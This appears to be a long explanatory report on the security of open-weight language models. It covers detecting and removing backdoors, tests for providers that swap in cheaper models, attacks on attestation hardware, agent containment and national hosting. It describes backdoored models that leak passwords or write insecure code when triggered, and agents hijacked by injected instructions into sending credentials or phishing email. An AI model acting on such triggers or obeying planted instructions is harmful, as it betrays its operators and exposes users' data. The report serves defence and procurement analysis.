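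Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the number in one secret position determined whether a list was a trigger. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. In a harder version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The two sides also scored nearly the same on three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words.

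But the defender needs representative examples of triggers, which a buyer checking a new model doesn't have. An investigator might have some after an attack. Kaneko also tried using an existing trigger-search tool to find examples, giving it the output that the backdoor made the model produce. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings and mostly failed with ten.

The proof doesn't cover a developer or insider who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites work from 2024 that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models, so that only someone with the secret could trigger the hidden behaviour.

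### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't certify a model in advance might still catch the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
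4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can nearly always win if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. The defender learns from the suspect function's answers to random inputs, predicts the answer to the new input, and raises an alarm if the function's answer differs. Rarer alterations make this defence easier because they are less likely to corrupt the answers the defender learns from, whereas in testing they are harder to find.

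With realistic computing power, whether a defender can succeed depends on the type of function. Christiano and colleagues proved that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable, a defender can defend it efficiently. For decision trees, defence can be faster than learning. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and related cryptography work, no efficient method can defend every program of moderate size.

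Large language models fall somewhere between these cases, and nobody has proved where. A method could fail on a deliberately obfuscated program and still work on models that come out of ordinary training. The favourable results also require the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and if the game allowed this, they could make it impossible for the defender to tell its two cases apart.

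### The theory of removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender might remove even an undetectable backdoor, just as people wash their hands without checking them for germs first.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. The arithmetic wraps round, like the hours on a clock. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out the *u*. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error soon becomes tiny. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to one particular sum would gain almost nothing, because the program would rarely receive that sum.

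The 2024 paper extends this idea to prediction problems in which the true answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't have to trust the model, but must know that the problem has this structure and check that the model is accurate on average. Cleaning a prediction can also take far fewer resources than training a new model. In the linear case, the number of queries the defender needs doesn't grow with the number of input variables.

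This requires the model to be more accurate than the answer the user needs. With *n* input variables, the basic method for linear problems guarantees an answer within δ of the right one only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20*n*). For 100 variables, that means the model must usually be 2,000 times as accurate as the answer.

Nobody has found a comparable structure in what people ask of language models. A user can't break "write a login page" into several random requests and combine the replies into a login page. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models.

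Another approach is to add random noise to the input and average the answers. The 2022 paper proved that this can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a bigger change, and too much noise also ruins the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

### Experiments on removing unknown backdoors

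Experiments on language models have had more success in practice, though without any proof. Iwahana and colleagues take a model that may have a backdoor, plant a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, and then train the model to ignore that trigger. They had noticed that backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways, even when their triggers look nothing alike. Removing the dummy might therefore disable the unknown backdoor too.

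They tested this on backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The table shows how often the unknown trigger still worked in Llama-3.1-8B after different defences.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | BEEAR, an earlier removal method | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
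| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

The comparison with ordinary training on refusals matters because the dummy method also teaches the model to refuse. The dummy method's much lower rates suggest that planting and removing the dummy has an effect beyond teaching refusals.

Across Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the method cut attack success rates from 55–93% to 0–7%. Helpfulness scores stayed roughly the same for Llama and Qwen but fell by 10–13% for Mistral. By contrast, BEEAR in one case cut Llama's score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. Each attack success rate comes from a single run on 99 prompts, so even a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

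The method failed when the two backdoors had different purposes. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely weakened one that made it answer harmful requests. The defender therefore has to guess the purpose of the attacker's backdoor, but not its trigger. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different purposes, which would take more work and might damage the model's abilities more.

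Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how far the effect spreads between different kinds of backdoor. They used eight backdoors and six models with up to 8 billion weights. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, turn positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or say "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They removed one backdoor at a time and tested the others.

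In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost untouched. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove and mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Training on clean text alone didn't weaken any of the eight backdoors, so the suppression wasn't simple forgetting.

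The effect also occurred with backdoors from an earlier stage of training. The developers of the Gaperon model family had planted French and German triggers during its original training. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either trigger also removed the other.

All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd phrases of that kind. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor with the emoji trigger, although those two backdoors had not strongly affected each other before.

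Removing a backdoor hardly changed the models' scores on standard tests, but the training a defender uses to plant dummy backdoors can lower those scores. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.7 to 70.0 during this training, and removal didn't restore it. Bouger and colleagues attribute the loss to the extra training on web text rather than to the backdoors.

Neither team tested this defence against an attacker who had prepared for it. Such an attacker could try to build a backdoor that changes the model's internal activity in an unusual way, so that removing a dummy wouldn't affect it.

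### How much a buyer can rely on

Scanning is still useful despite the impossibility proofs. The proofs show what an ideal attacker could do to particular kinds of network, and the full-access results don't cover language models as developers normally train and release them. An attacker who fine-tunes a Qwen model for half an hour may leave plenty of detectable traces, and scanners have found many backdoors of this kind.

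How much a clean scan should reassure a buyer depends on whether the scanner would have caught the backdoor in question. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If it catches 90% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

If the scanner catches the attacker's method only 10% of the time, the same clean result lowers the probability that the model is compromised only to about 0.95%. The buyer usually doesn't know which case applies.

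Removal has a similar weakness, because a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone. Removal is most useful when the buyer can name the behaviour to prevent, such as answering harmful requests, and has the resources to retest the model's abilities afterwards.

Someone may also have to remove a backdoor discovered after release. The developer of a closed model can replace the model for everyone, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Casper and colleagues point out that copies of an open-weight model stay in use, so each user would have to install a corrected version or repair their own copy.

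The software company would want to prevent its coding agent from writing insecure code for certain customers. Neither removal team tested a backdoor like that. The company could plant a dummy backdoor that made the model write flawed code and then train it away, but it would be relying on results from tests on insults, language switching and harmful requests, and the process might also make the model worse at programming.

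## What controlling the infrastructure protects

Scanning and removal deal only with the weights. Whoever controls the machines can still read every request or replace the weights, however carefully someone checked the originals.

A company can use an open-weight model through the developer's service or another hosting provider. It can also install the model itself, on rented cloud machines or on machines it owns.

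| | Developer's service | Third-party provider | Rented private cloud | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees prompts | The developer | The provider, and any marketplace that passes requests on | The customer, and in principle the cloud company | The customer |
| Who can change the model unannounced | The developer | The provider | The customer, and in principle the cloud company | The customer |
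| Who keeps logs | The developer | The provider | The customer keeps prompts and answers, the cloud company keeps account and network records | The customer |
| Who can cut access | The developer | The provider | The cloud company | No outside company, once the customer has the files |

The cloud company can in principle read a customer's data because it owns the hardware and runs the software that divides that hardware among customers. Its contracts may forbid staff to look at the data, but they don't make looking technically impossible. An intruder can also gain the owner's powers under any of these hosting arrangements.

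Services can change without any intention to deceive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the standing instructions of xAI's Grok on the social network X. It also cites bugs at Anthropic that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. These models are closed, but a developer that hosts its own open-weight model has the same control over it.

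Providers of the same open-weight model also differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese marketplace where 23 providers offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1 in late 2025. It found that they differed in speed, in how much text they accepted at once, and in how they reported errors. It did not test whether the providers' weights were identical.

Buyers can't assume that a cloud provider has evaluated every model in its catalogue. Microsoft says it has evaluated the models it sells directly through Azure, its cloud platform. But models from partners and the community made up the vast majority of the catalogue in its 2025 documentation, and Microsoft's terms class those that Azure doesn't sell directly as "Non-Microsoft Products". Microsoft makes customers responsible for reading a model's documentation and choosing a suitable one. Even for the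 models it sells directly, the benchmarking it describes measures performance, not whether a model has a backdoor.

### Whether providers serve the model they advertise

A provider can save money by answering with a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one the customer pays for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the provider's answers and a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends each prompt to both several times and counts the positions at which two answers match. The distance between the two models is then

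average match between two provider answers + average match between two trusted answers − 2 × average match between one of each

If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, the distance should be close to zero. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed and watermarked versions of five models at a median rate of 77.4%.

"Model Equality Testing" tested 31 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Together AI's passed every one. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Together AI, though the team says it shared no results with the providers before publication. An honest provider might still fail by mishandling a setting such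 as temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

A provider that expects an audit can make it much harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the same test did no better than chance when a provider sent only a fifth of requests to a compressed model. Programs trained to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's were also no better than guessing, with about half their answers right. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

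*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this kind of partial substitution. The auditor measures how surprising each answer is to a trusted copy of the advertised model:

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers use different temperatures, which shifts all the scores together. The test finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero, then counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3. A few answers from another model should still stand out after this adjustment.

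With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected it in the comparisons with short answers. But the new test also never detected 10% substitution when the provider mixed in the previous Qwen release from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings. Even at 25% substitution, it succeeded only 7% of the time.

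The researchers used providers' documentation and a short test to class 26 endpoints as honest. The false-alarm rate on each of these was at most 6.9%. If results were independent, a customer who audited the endpoint with the highest rate every month would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.931¹²). One failed audit is therefore a reason to test again before accusing the provider.

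Unofficial resellers look much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which sell access to leading, mostly closed models without documenting where they send requests. At three such services, 11 of 24 endpoints gave answers that best matched a model other than the one advertised. In a controlled test, the method wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so false positives would explain only about one of the 11 mismatches. But in at least two cases the best match was a larger model than the one advertised, which a seller trying to cut costs would have no reason to supply.

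An endpoint can also pass an identity check but perform badly. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The study excluded OpenRouter and the ordinary cloud hosts, so its failure rate doesn't apply to the providers that most companies would consider.

A provider that is honest at first may change the model later. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to next tokens and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two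 declined to give details, although one of the two that replied said it made changes regularly.

The researchers couldn't tell whether a provider had changed the weights, the software or the hardware. Only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded would return token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoid needing them by finding prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost equally probable. Even a tiny change to the model can then alter which token it outputs, so they can detect the change from the answers alone.

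Open weights also allow a more direct check, because a customer can replay the provider's work. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, assume that the provider and the customer use the same random numbers to choose tokens. The customer runs the provider's answer through a trusted copy and calculates for each token

δ = score of the token the trusted copy would choose − score of the token the provider returned

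Both scores include the same random noise. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, giving a δ of zero, and small rounding differences between chips explained most of the mismatches. The method detected compression to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A customer can run this test without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness.

Karvonen and colleagues also cite Moonshot's own checks of companies hosting Kimi K2. On some hosts, the model's tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of Moonshot's reference version. A coding agent depends on tool calls, so a badly configured host could make it unreliable even if the weights were genuine.

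These tests are useful to a customer who suspects a provider of cutting costs. But a provider that altered one answer in a million, for one customer, would pass any test based on a sample. Replaying every answer could expose the change, but the customer would need machines large enough to run the model.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use a machine without trusting its owner. The processor keeps data in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, whose memory it encrypts. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, the protection should hold even when an attacker has full control of the system's other software. Attestation gives the customer evidence that this protection is in place:

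1. The machine calculates hashes of the software it loads, which can include the model's weights.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
4. The customer sends encrypted requests that only the protected area can read.

If all this works, the customer knows that genuine hardware is running the agreed files. This would rule out the rare, targeted substitution that sampling misses. But the customer can know which hashes to expect only if the serving software and the weights are public. An attestation also does not show how the model behaves. A backdoored model would still get a valid attestation, as would serving software with an undiscovered flaw.

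The slowdown can be modest. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA chip, with and without the protection. With it, the model produced about 3% less text per second when handling 64 requests at once, and 15% less when handling one. These figures may not apply to a model like Kimi K3, which needs many chips that constantly exchange data.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that each involve attaching a small device to the server's memory:

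- In Battering RAM, a device costing less than 50 euros let researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham read and change protected memory.
- In WireTap, researchers recorded encrypted memory and built a dictionary linking the encrypted values to the original data, as Intel (2025) describes.
- TEE.fail extended such attacks from DDR4 memory to the newer DDR5, with equipment costing under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

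TEE.fail is the most serious of these attacks for attestation because it extracted some of the secret keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can run an AI model without any protection and still send the customer a valid attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports a demonstration in which a forged attestation with nonsensical hashes passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

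AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because its technology was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel takes the same position on such attacks.

An attacker needs physical access to a server and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). A remote hacker would rarely have both, but the hosting company could. Attestation is therefore weakest against the host, the party the customer most wanted to guard against. It still makes spying harder for employees of the host who have only software access, and a large cloud company may notice if someone tampers with its servers. Who can enter the building therefore also matters to a customer choosing a host for its attestation.

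### Why Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried leading models through commercial services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The services' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

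Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, mainly so that no outside company could refuse the work. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face described keeping the attack data and credentials in-house as a second benefit. It now advises others to prepare for emergencies by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves.

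The case is good evidence that self-hosting gives a customer control over access, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is free of hidden behaviour. An agent that reads an attacker's commands could also follow instructions hidden among them. None of the public attacks that CAISI tried had hijacked GLM-5.2, which is somewhat reassuring.

Running its own systems also did not protect Hugging Face from the original attack. A malicious dataset ran code on one of its processing machines, and from there the attacker collected credentials and moved into several other internal systems.

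### What weights can and can't do by themselves

The common claim that a Chinese model on a company's own servers can't send data to China is true of the weights themselves. The serving software only does arithmetic with them to choose each token, and this arithmetic doesn't open files or network connections. For data to leave, a program has to send it. Without malicious code in the download or a flaw in the serving software, that program would have to be one that acts on the text the model writes.

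Many programs now act on a model's output. If a developer runs code the model wrote, the code can do anything the developer's account allows. An agent's wrapper runs the model's text as commands, often without anyone reading them first. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to Beijing in Cohere's test, the model only produced the text of the commands, and the agent's tools carried them out. Even a chat window can leak information if it automatically loads an image from a web address the model wrote.

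A model can also do harm without sending any data out. For example, a bank's model could approve a fraudulent loan when its input contains a trigger, even with no internet connection.

### Containing an agent

Four standard safeguards limit the damage an agent can do, whether the cause is a backdoor, a hijacking or a mistake:

- Restricted outbound traffic lets the agent's machine contact only approved addresses.
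- Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires.
- Isolated execution confines its commands to a sandbox, ideally one that the company deletes afterwards.
- Review of generated code means that a person or a testing program checks it before the company uses it.

Each suits different hidden behaviours.

| Hidden behaviour | What would help most | How it could still do harm |
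|---|---|---|
| The agent uploads passwords when it sees a certain comment | Restricted traffic, and keeping passwords out of its reach | It sends them through an approved site |
| It deletes or alters files after a certain date | Least privilege and isolated execution | It damages files that the task requires |
| It installs malware while testing code | Isolated execution | The malware escapes through a flaw in the sandbox |
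| It writes insecure code for certain customers | Review of generated code | The reviewer misses the flaw |
| It gives false or one-sided answers | None of the four | Someone believes them |

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates two of the weak points. The attacker controlled its agents through ordinary public services, some of which might well be on a company's list of approved addresses. The attack could also spread because one compromised machine led to credentials for others. Stricter privileges on that machine might have contained the attack even after the malicious dataset had run.

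Code review is the only one of the four aimed at insecure code, and it is hard to do well. Hirundo's attacks on apps written by Qwen3-Coder exposed many flaws that a scanner had missed, so attacking a test copy of the program is a better check than scanning alone. Review works best with isolation, because the agent may run the code before anyone checks it.

The software company with the Kimi coding agent could combine all four. The agent would work in a disposable copy of the repository, with no customer data or passwords in it. It would download software packages from an internal server that holds only approved versions, so it wouldn't need the internet. It would then submit its changes to a reviewer, and a separate system that the agent couldn't access would publish them.

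## Whether hosting a model in one country makes it secure

Many companies rely on a simpler precaution than containing an agent, which is to run the model on servers in their own country. At its strongest, the argument for this goes:

1. If a foreign model runs on domestic servers, no data leaves the country.
2. No foreign party can alter the model once it is there.
3. So the model is secure.

Kimchi's *A model weight file can't call home! The case for Open-weight models* (2026) argues that weights can't open a network connection and that the developer has no link to a copy after it is downloaded. DeepSeek can't see who runs its weights, just as the developers of PostgreSQL, a free database program, can't see what its users look up. Kimchi sells hosting for open-weight models, so it has an interest in the argument, but this part of it is correct.

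In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held over a million log entries, including users' chat histories. Prompts from people running DeepSeek's weights on their own hardware were not in the database, because those prompts had never reached DeepSeek.

### Whether data can still leave

A server's location doesn't determine who can log in to it. In 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in a case largely about staff in China who could read European users' data remotely. A host might also keep backups in another country or send its logs to a foreign monitoring company. Whether data stays in the country therefore depends on how the operator runs the servers, and a customer would have to ask about remote access, backups and logs.

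Hosting a model in one country gives even less security when the model runs as an agent, because an agent can send data out itself. CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek showed this with downloaded weights running on US government servers. *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* (Thomas, 2026) reports that attackers' hidden instructions led the DeepSeek agents to try to send out login credentials in 37% of test cases, compared with an average of 4% for leading US models. The agents tried to send phishing emails in 48% of cases, compared with 3% for the US models.

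OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss also tried to send the phishing emails, 48% of the time, so this weakness isn't specific to Chinese models. A company that moved either model onto domestic servers and gave it an email account would still have had this problem.

### Whether a foreign party can still alter the model

The second premise is true of a stored copy, because Moonshot can't change or take back a file on a customer's server. Thomas mentions a report in *Time* that Chinese officials had talked with several developers about restricting foreign access to leading models. Under such a restriction, a company that already had the weights could keep using them.

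However, the premise covers only changes made after the download. The developer or someone else could have put a backdoor into the weights earlier, and the customer's copy would still contain it. Most customers also want newer versions, and each update gives the developer another chance to change the model's behaviour.

The host can also alter the model, and it may be less independent of the developer than customers assume. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that customers might never see the terms. Nothing suggests that these agreements give Moonshot access to prompts, but a customer with a strict policy should ask the host whether they do.

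### Location, operator, jurisdiction and origin

People use "hosted here" for several facts that need not go together:

- Location is where the servers stand.
- The operator is the company that runs them.
- Jurisdiction is the legal power of a state over a company, its staff or its data.
- Origin is who trained the weights.

It is easy to confuse who developed a model with who runs it. Just Security warns that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), so "Chinese systems" may process millions of fragments of American code a day. Zhipu receives that code if it runs the servers, but not if the models run on an American company's servers, in which case only their origin is Chinese.

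Jurisdiction is the hardest of the four to see because it depends on laws that can apply across borders. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Kimchi is right that Article 7 can't affect a file in a Frankfurt data centre, since no Chinese company is involved when the model runs. Kimchi describes the law as compelling companies that operate services, but it also applies to a developer while it is training the weights. Chinese officials could in principle ask for a backdoor before release, and hosting the model in Frankfurt wouldn't remove it. There is no public evidence that they have asked for one.

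American law also reaches abroad. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft had fought a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents, and the company can contest the order in court. The act is narrower than Article 7 because it deals with disclosing data and creates no general duty to help intelligence agencies, although those agencies have other powers under separate laws.

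### Data residency and data sovereignty

Data residency means that a company stores and processes data in a particular country, while data sovereignty means that only that country's authorities have legal power over the data. A cloud company can promise residency in a contract, but the contract can't remove another state's legal power over the data.

In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' consent, he said he could not, and added that it had never happened. Microsoft does offer to keep European customers' data in Europe, but that offer does not include the guarantee he was asked for.

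Encryption protects prompts sent to a hosted AI model less well than it protects stored files. A customer can encrypt a file and keep the key, so a court order to the host produces only unreadable data. But serving software normally needs to read the prompt, so the host's machine has to decrypt it. Confidential computing is meant to protect the decrypted prompt, though recent attacks have weakened its protection against whoever has physical control of the server. A simpler measure is to choose a host that doesn't keep prompts and so can't hand over past ones, though an order could still require it to start keeping them.

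### Five ways to use a DeepSeek model

The distinctions are easier to see if the origin stays the same. In all five cases below, DeepSeek trained the weights.

| Case | Location | Operator | States with power over the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | China | DeepSeek | China |
| A US company's cloud | US | The US company | US |
| A Chinese cloud company's US data centre | US | The Chinese company or its subsidiary | US, and China at least through the parent company |
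| A US company's data centre in Europe | An EU country | The US company or its subsidiary | The EU country, and the US |
| An offline machine | The customer's building | The customer | The customer's own country |

The next table shows how far each arrangement, with no other safeguard, settles the four questions about security.

| Case | Can the files harm the machine? | Is this the model its maker published? | Will it behave as expected? | Who can read or alter the traffic? |
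|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | No weights to load, but the app may have flaws | Not settled | Not settled | DeepSeek, and China through it |
| A US company's cloud | The risk moves to the host | Not settled | Not settled | The host, and the US through it |
| A Chinese cloud company's US data centre | The risk moves to the host | Not settled | Not settled | The host, and possibly both states through it |
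| A US company's data centre in Europe | The risk moves to the host | Not settled | Not settled | The host, and both states through it |
| An offline machine | They can, but the damage can't spread over a network | Not settled | Not settled | Only people with access to the machine |

Moving a model from one row to another can change the last column a great deal, but it never settles the two middle columns. A customer still has to compare hashes to know which model is running, and has only imperfect tests and scans to judge its behaviour.

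A rule that requires only "US servers" would allow both of the American data centres, although a Chinese parent company controls one of them. Similarly, a French ministry that uses a data centre near Paris might still be exposed to American court orders if an American company controls it.

An offline machine gives the most protection against leaks. A Chinese military project planned an offline network for models from four Chinese developers, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But a trigger for hidden behaviour can still arrive in an ordinary document that someone loads onto the machine. Staff also have to carry in every update by hand, including security fixes for the serving software.

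Controlling the operator costs money too. Thomas estimates the cost of running eight data-centre chips around the clock at two dollars per chip-hour:

8 × $2 × 730 hours = $11,680 a month

In August 2026 DeepSeek's own service charged $0.28 per million output tokens for its V4-Flash model, so the same money would have bought almost 42 billion output tokens. Few companies could use that many, so those that pay for private hosting usually do so for confidentiality.

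Hosting a model locally also has a legal benefit. Under UK data protection law, a company that sends personal data to a Chinese service is making a restricted international transfer, so it needs contractual safeguards and an assessment of whether the recipient can honour them under Chinese law. Thomas explains that running the same weights on the company's own UK servers involves no transfer, so these rules don't apply. The company must still keep the data secure. For instance, if its document permissions are wrong, a private model can show confidential files to the wrong staff.

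### Airbnb and DoorDash

The House committees' investigation of Airbnb gives an example of a Chinese model running on American servers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on the infrastructure of a US-based service provider. One is an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

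Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in May that lawmakers who worried about Chinese access to users' data were "misunderstanding" the technology. "We are not providing data to any Chinese companies," he said (Bloomberg Tax, *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

In their November report, the committees largely accepted this point. They said US hosting substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, according to Prokerala. Airbnb and DoorDash also told the committees that they had not paid Chinese developers and had no contracts with them.

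The finding covers only what happens "directly", so a hijacked agent or a careless subcontractor could still send data out. It also relies mainly on the companies' own documents, briefings and written answers.

The committees' remaining concern was the model's origin. The House Homeland Security Committee argues in the report's foreword that a company that adopts a model also takes on the influence of the people who trained it, including their priorities and assumptions. Airbnb's hosting arrangement doesn't address this concern or show how well the assistant resists manipulation, which matters because any guest can send it a message.

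DoorDash's case shows how difficult it can be to keep track of such models. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company reported 25 model families, but it counted only those that had cost at least $5,000 each in computing and operation, so it may have left out smaller uses. Companies can download the weights without paying the developer, so spending records are a poor measure of how widely the models are used. DoorDash said it could replace most of the models almost immediately, though one might take six months.

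### How hosting changes censorship

Hosting can affect a model's answers because an online service can add filters that aren't in the weights. In an informal test in early 2025, a writer asked DeepSeek and Qwen models whether anything politically significant had happened in China in 1989, and whether Xi Jinping was a good president.

| Where the model ran | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's laptop | Answered both | Answered both |
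| The developer's own service | Refused both | Answered about 1989, gave an error about Xi |
| Nebius, a cloud company with European data centres | Refused the 1989 question, answered about Xi in Chinese in the style of state media | Answered both |

The Qwen results are consistent with Alibaba's service having a filter that the downloaded model lacked. DeepSeek's are harder to explain, since Nebius had no obvious reason to censor questions about 1989. The laptop ran DeepSeek-V2, while the two services may have been running a newer or larger model. Each question was asked only once, so some of the differences could also be chance.

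Larger tests, including CAISI's, have found plenty of censorship in both English and Chinese without an online filter. Just Security notes that locally hosted Chinese models can deny the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found DeepSeek-R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states.

A customer can therefore avoid the developer's filters by moving a model to a different host, but the model will keep what it learned in training, including any tendency to write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject.

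Just Security accepts that a model running on American hardware sends no data to China and that Beijing can't manipulate it through an online service. It concludes, "That is true, but it is not enough," which seems to me the right verdict on the whole argument.

### Restrictions on the DeepSeek app and its weights

Governments have mostly restricted DeepSeek's app rather than its weights, mainly out of concern about where users' data went. South Korea's privacy regulator found that in early 2025 DeepSeek had transferred data on about 1.5 million South Korean users, including the text of prompts, to companies in China, among them a ByteDance subsidiary. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* summarises an earlier congressional finding that Americans' data went to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government classes as a Chinese military company.

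Italy blocked DeepSeek's service for its residents in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government use within days, and South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Private companies in those countries could still download the model's weights.

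Thomas reports that in 2025 the US Department of Energy extended its restriction on the app to downloadable model files, though only on its own systems. This makes it too simple to say, as Kimchi did in August 2026, that seven countries had restricted the app on government devices and none had restricted the weights.

In a broader US order that became public in October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That wording appears to include an American company's product that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. It is less clear whether it includes a model trained on DeepSeek's answers.

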